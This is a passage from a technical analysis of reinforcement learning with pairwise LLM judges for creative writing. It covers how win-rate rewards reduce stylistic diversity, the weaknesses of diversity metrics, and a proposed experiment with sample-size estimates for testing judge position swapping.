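Rewarding average win rates encourages this whenever readers' tastes differ. Suppose 55% of readers prefer lush prose, 45% prefer plain prose, and the judge's verdicts match these shares exactly. A lush response beats a plain one 55% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 higher, no matter how common lush prose has become. Under an idealised KL penalty of strength β, the log-odds of lush prose eventually rise by 0.1/β. With β = 0.04, a policy that starts with an even mix of the two styles ends up writing lush prose 92% of the time. With β = 0.001, the value used in the role-playing experiments,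 it would write almost nothing else if training ran long enough.

The loss of variety then appears as an improvement in average win rate. The policy that always writes lush prose wins 52.5% of comparisons against one that writes an even mixture of styles. It also gives 55% of readers the style they prefer, compared with 50% for the mixture, so random variety doesn't help individual users. A policy that could work out which style each reader wanted would satisfy all of them, but raters' judgments of which response is better in general cannot reveal this ability. Measuring it would require the people who wrote the requests to judge the answers themselves or state their preferences beforehand.

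### What diversity measures capture

A diversity score also does not separate useful variety from noise. The ablation that paired scalar rewards with a diversity reward raised the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.67 for the untrained model to 0.75, and the average distance from each response to its nearest neighbour from 0.14 to 0.37. However, its style score was far below that of the full method. Counting only the distinct responses that readers find acceptable would be more informative.

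The diversity reward in PPR-GDE has a different weakness. The software rescales each response's distance from the mean to between 0 and 1 within its subgroup, and gives every response 0 if the distances barely differ. A subgroup of two duplicate pairs at equal distances from the mean therefore gets no bonus, although it contains two separate ideas.

Comparing responses to one prompt also misses habits that recur across prompts. In the examples that Cao and colleagues published, Li Bai's speech ends with a stage direction in which he walks away under the moon, and one of the emperor's speeches ends with him walking out of the palace hall. Two selected examples cannot establish a pattern, but if a policy ended every scene this way, its responses to each prompt could still form many clusters, even though a reader who talked to several characters would notice the repetition.

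### An experiment to isolate the benefit of swapping

None of these results shows how much a policy gains when its judge compares each pair of responses in both orders. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same judge, prompts, reward formula and number of judge calls, changing only the order of the responses. It should compare responses with a reference response rather than with each other. In a single round of random pairs, the numbering of the responses is unrelated to their quality, so always showing the lower-numbered one first is equivalent to choosing the order at random.

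For each response, the judge would make two comparisons with the same reference, and the reward would be the average verdict. There would be three versions:

- In the fixed-order version, the policy's response comes first both times.
- In the random-order version, the software chooses the order separately for each call.
- In the both-orders version, the response comes first once and second once.

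The judge would need to sample with some randomness, since otherwise repeating a comparison in the same order would add no information. All three versions would count disagreements as half a win. Discarding them, as PPR-GDE does, would need a separate test.

With GRPO, using a fixed order might work as well as using both orders, and using a random order should work worst if the judge is strongly biased. Repeating the experiment with a nearly neutral judge would show whether any benefit comes from correcting position bias. Each version would also need several training runs, since chance differences between runs could easily exceed the effect of swapping.

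Researchers have done parts of this. The SERL experiments compared policies trained with and without swapping, but the policy was also learning to judge, and AI models evaluated the results. Xu and colleagues ran order tests on Rubric-ARM and on RM-R1-7B, another reasoning judge. Reversing the pairs lowered the accuracy of one version of RM-R1-7B from 81.8% to 69.9% on a test of instruction following. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* also tests image judges in both orders. Both sets of order tests measure judge accuracy, which is an unreliable guide to the quality of the policies that the judges are used to train.

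Human raters should compare responses from the trained policies in random order, without knowing which policy produced each one. They should rate several checkpoints chosen in advance, because a method that only delays over-optimisation could look better at step 200 but no better at step 1,000.

The study would have to be large. If one policy truly wins 55% of the comparisons that are not ties, detecting this with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 780 decided comparisons. In the human test of Writing-R1 against its scalar-trained counterpart, 72% of comparisons were ties. At that rate, raters would have to compare responses to about 2,800 requests. Detecting a 60% win rate would take about 700 requests.
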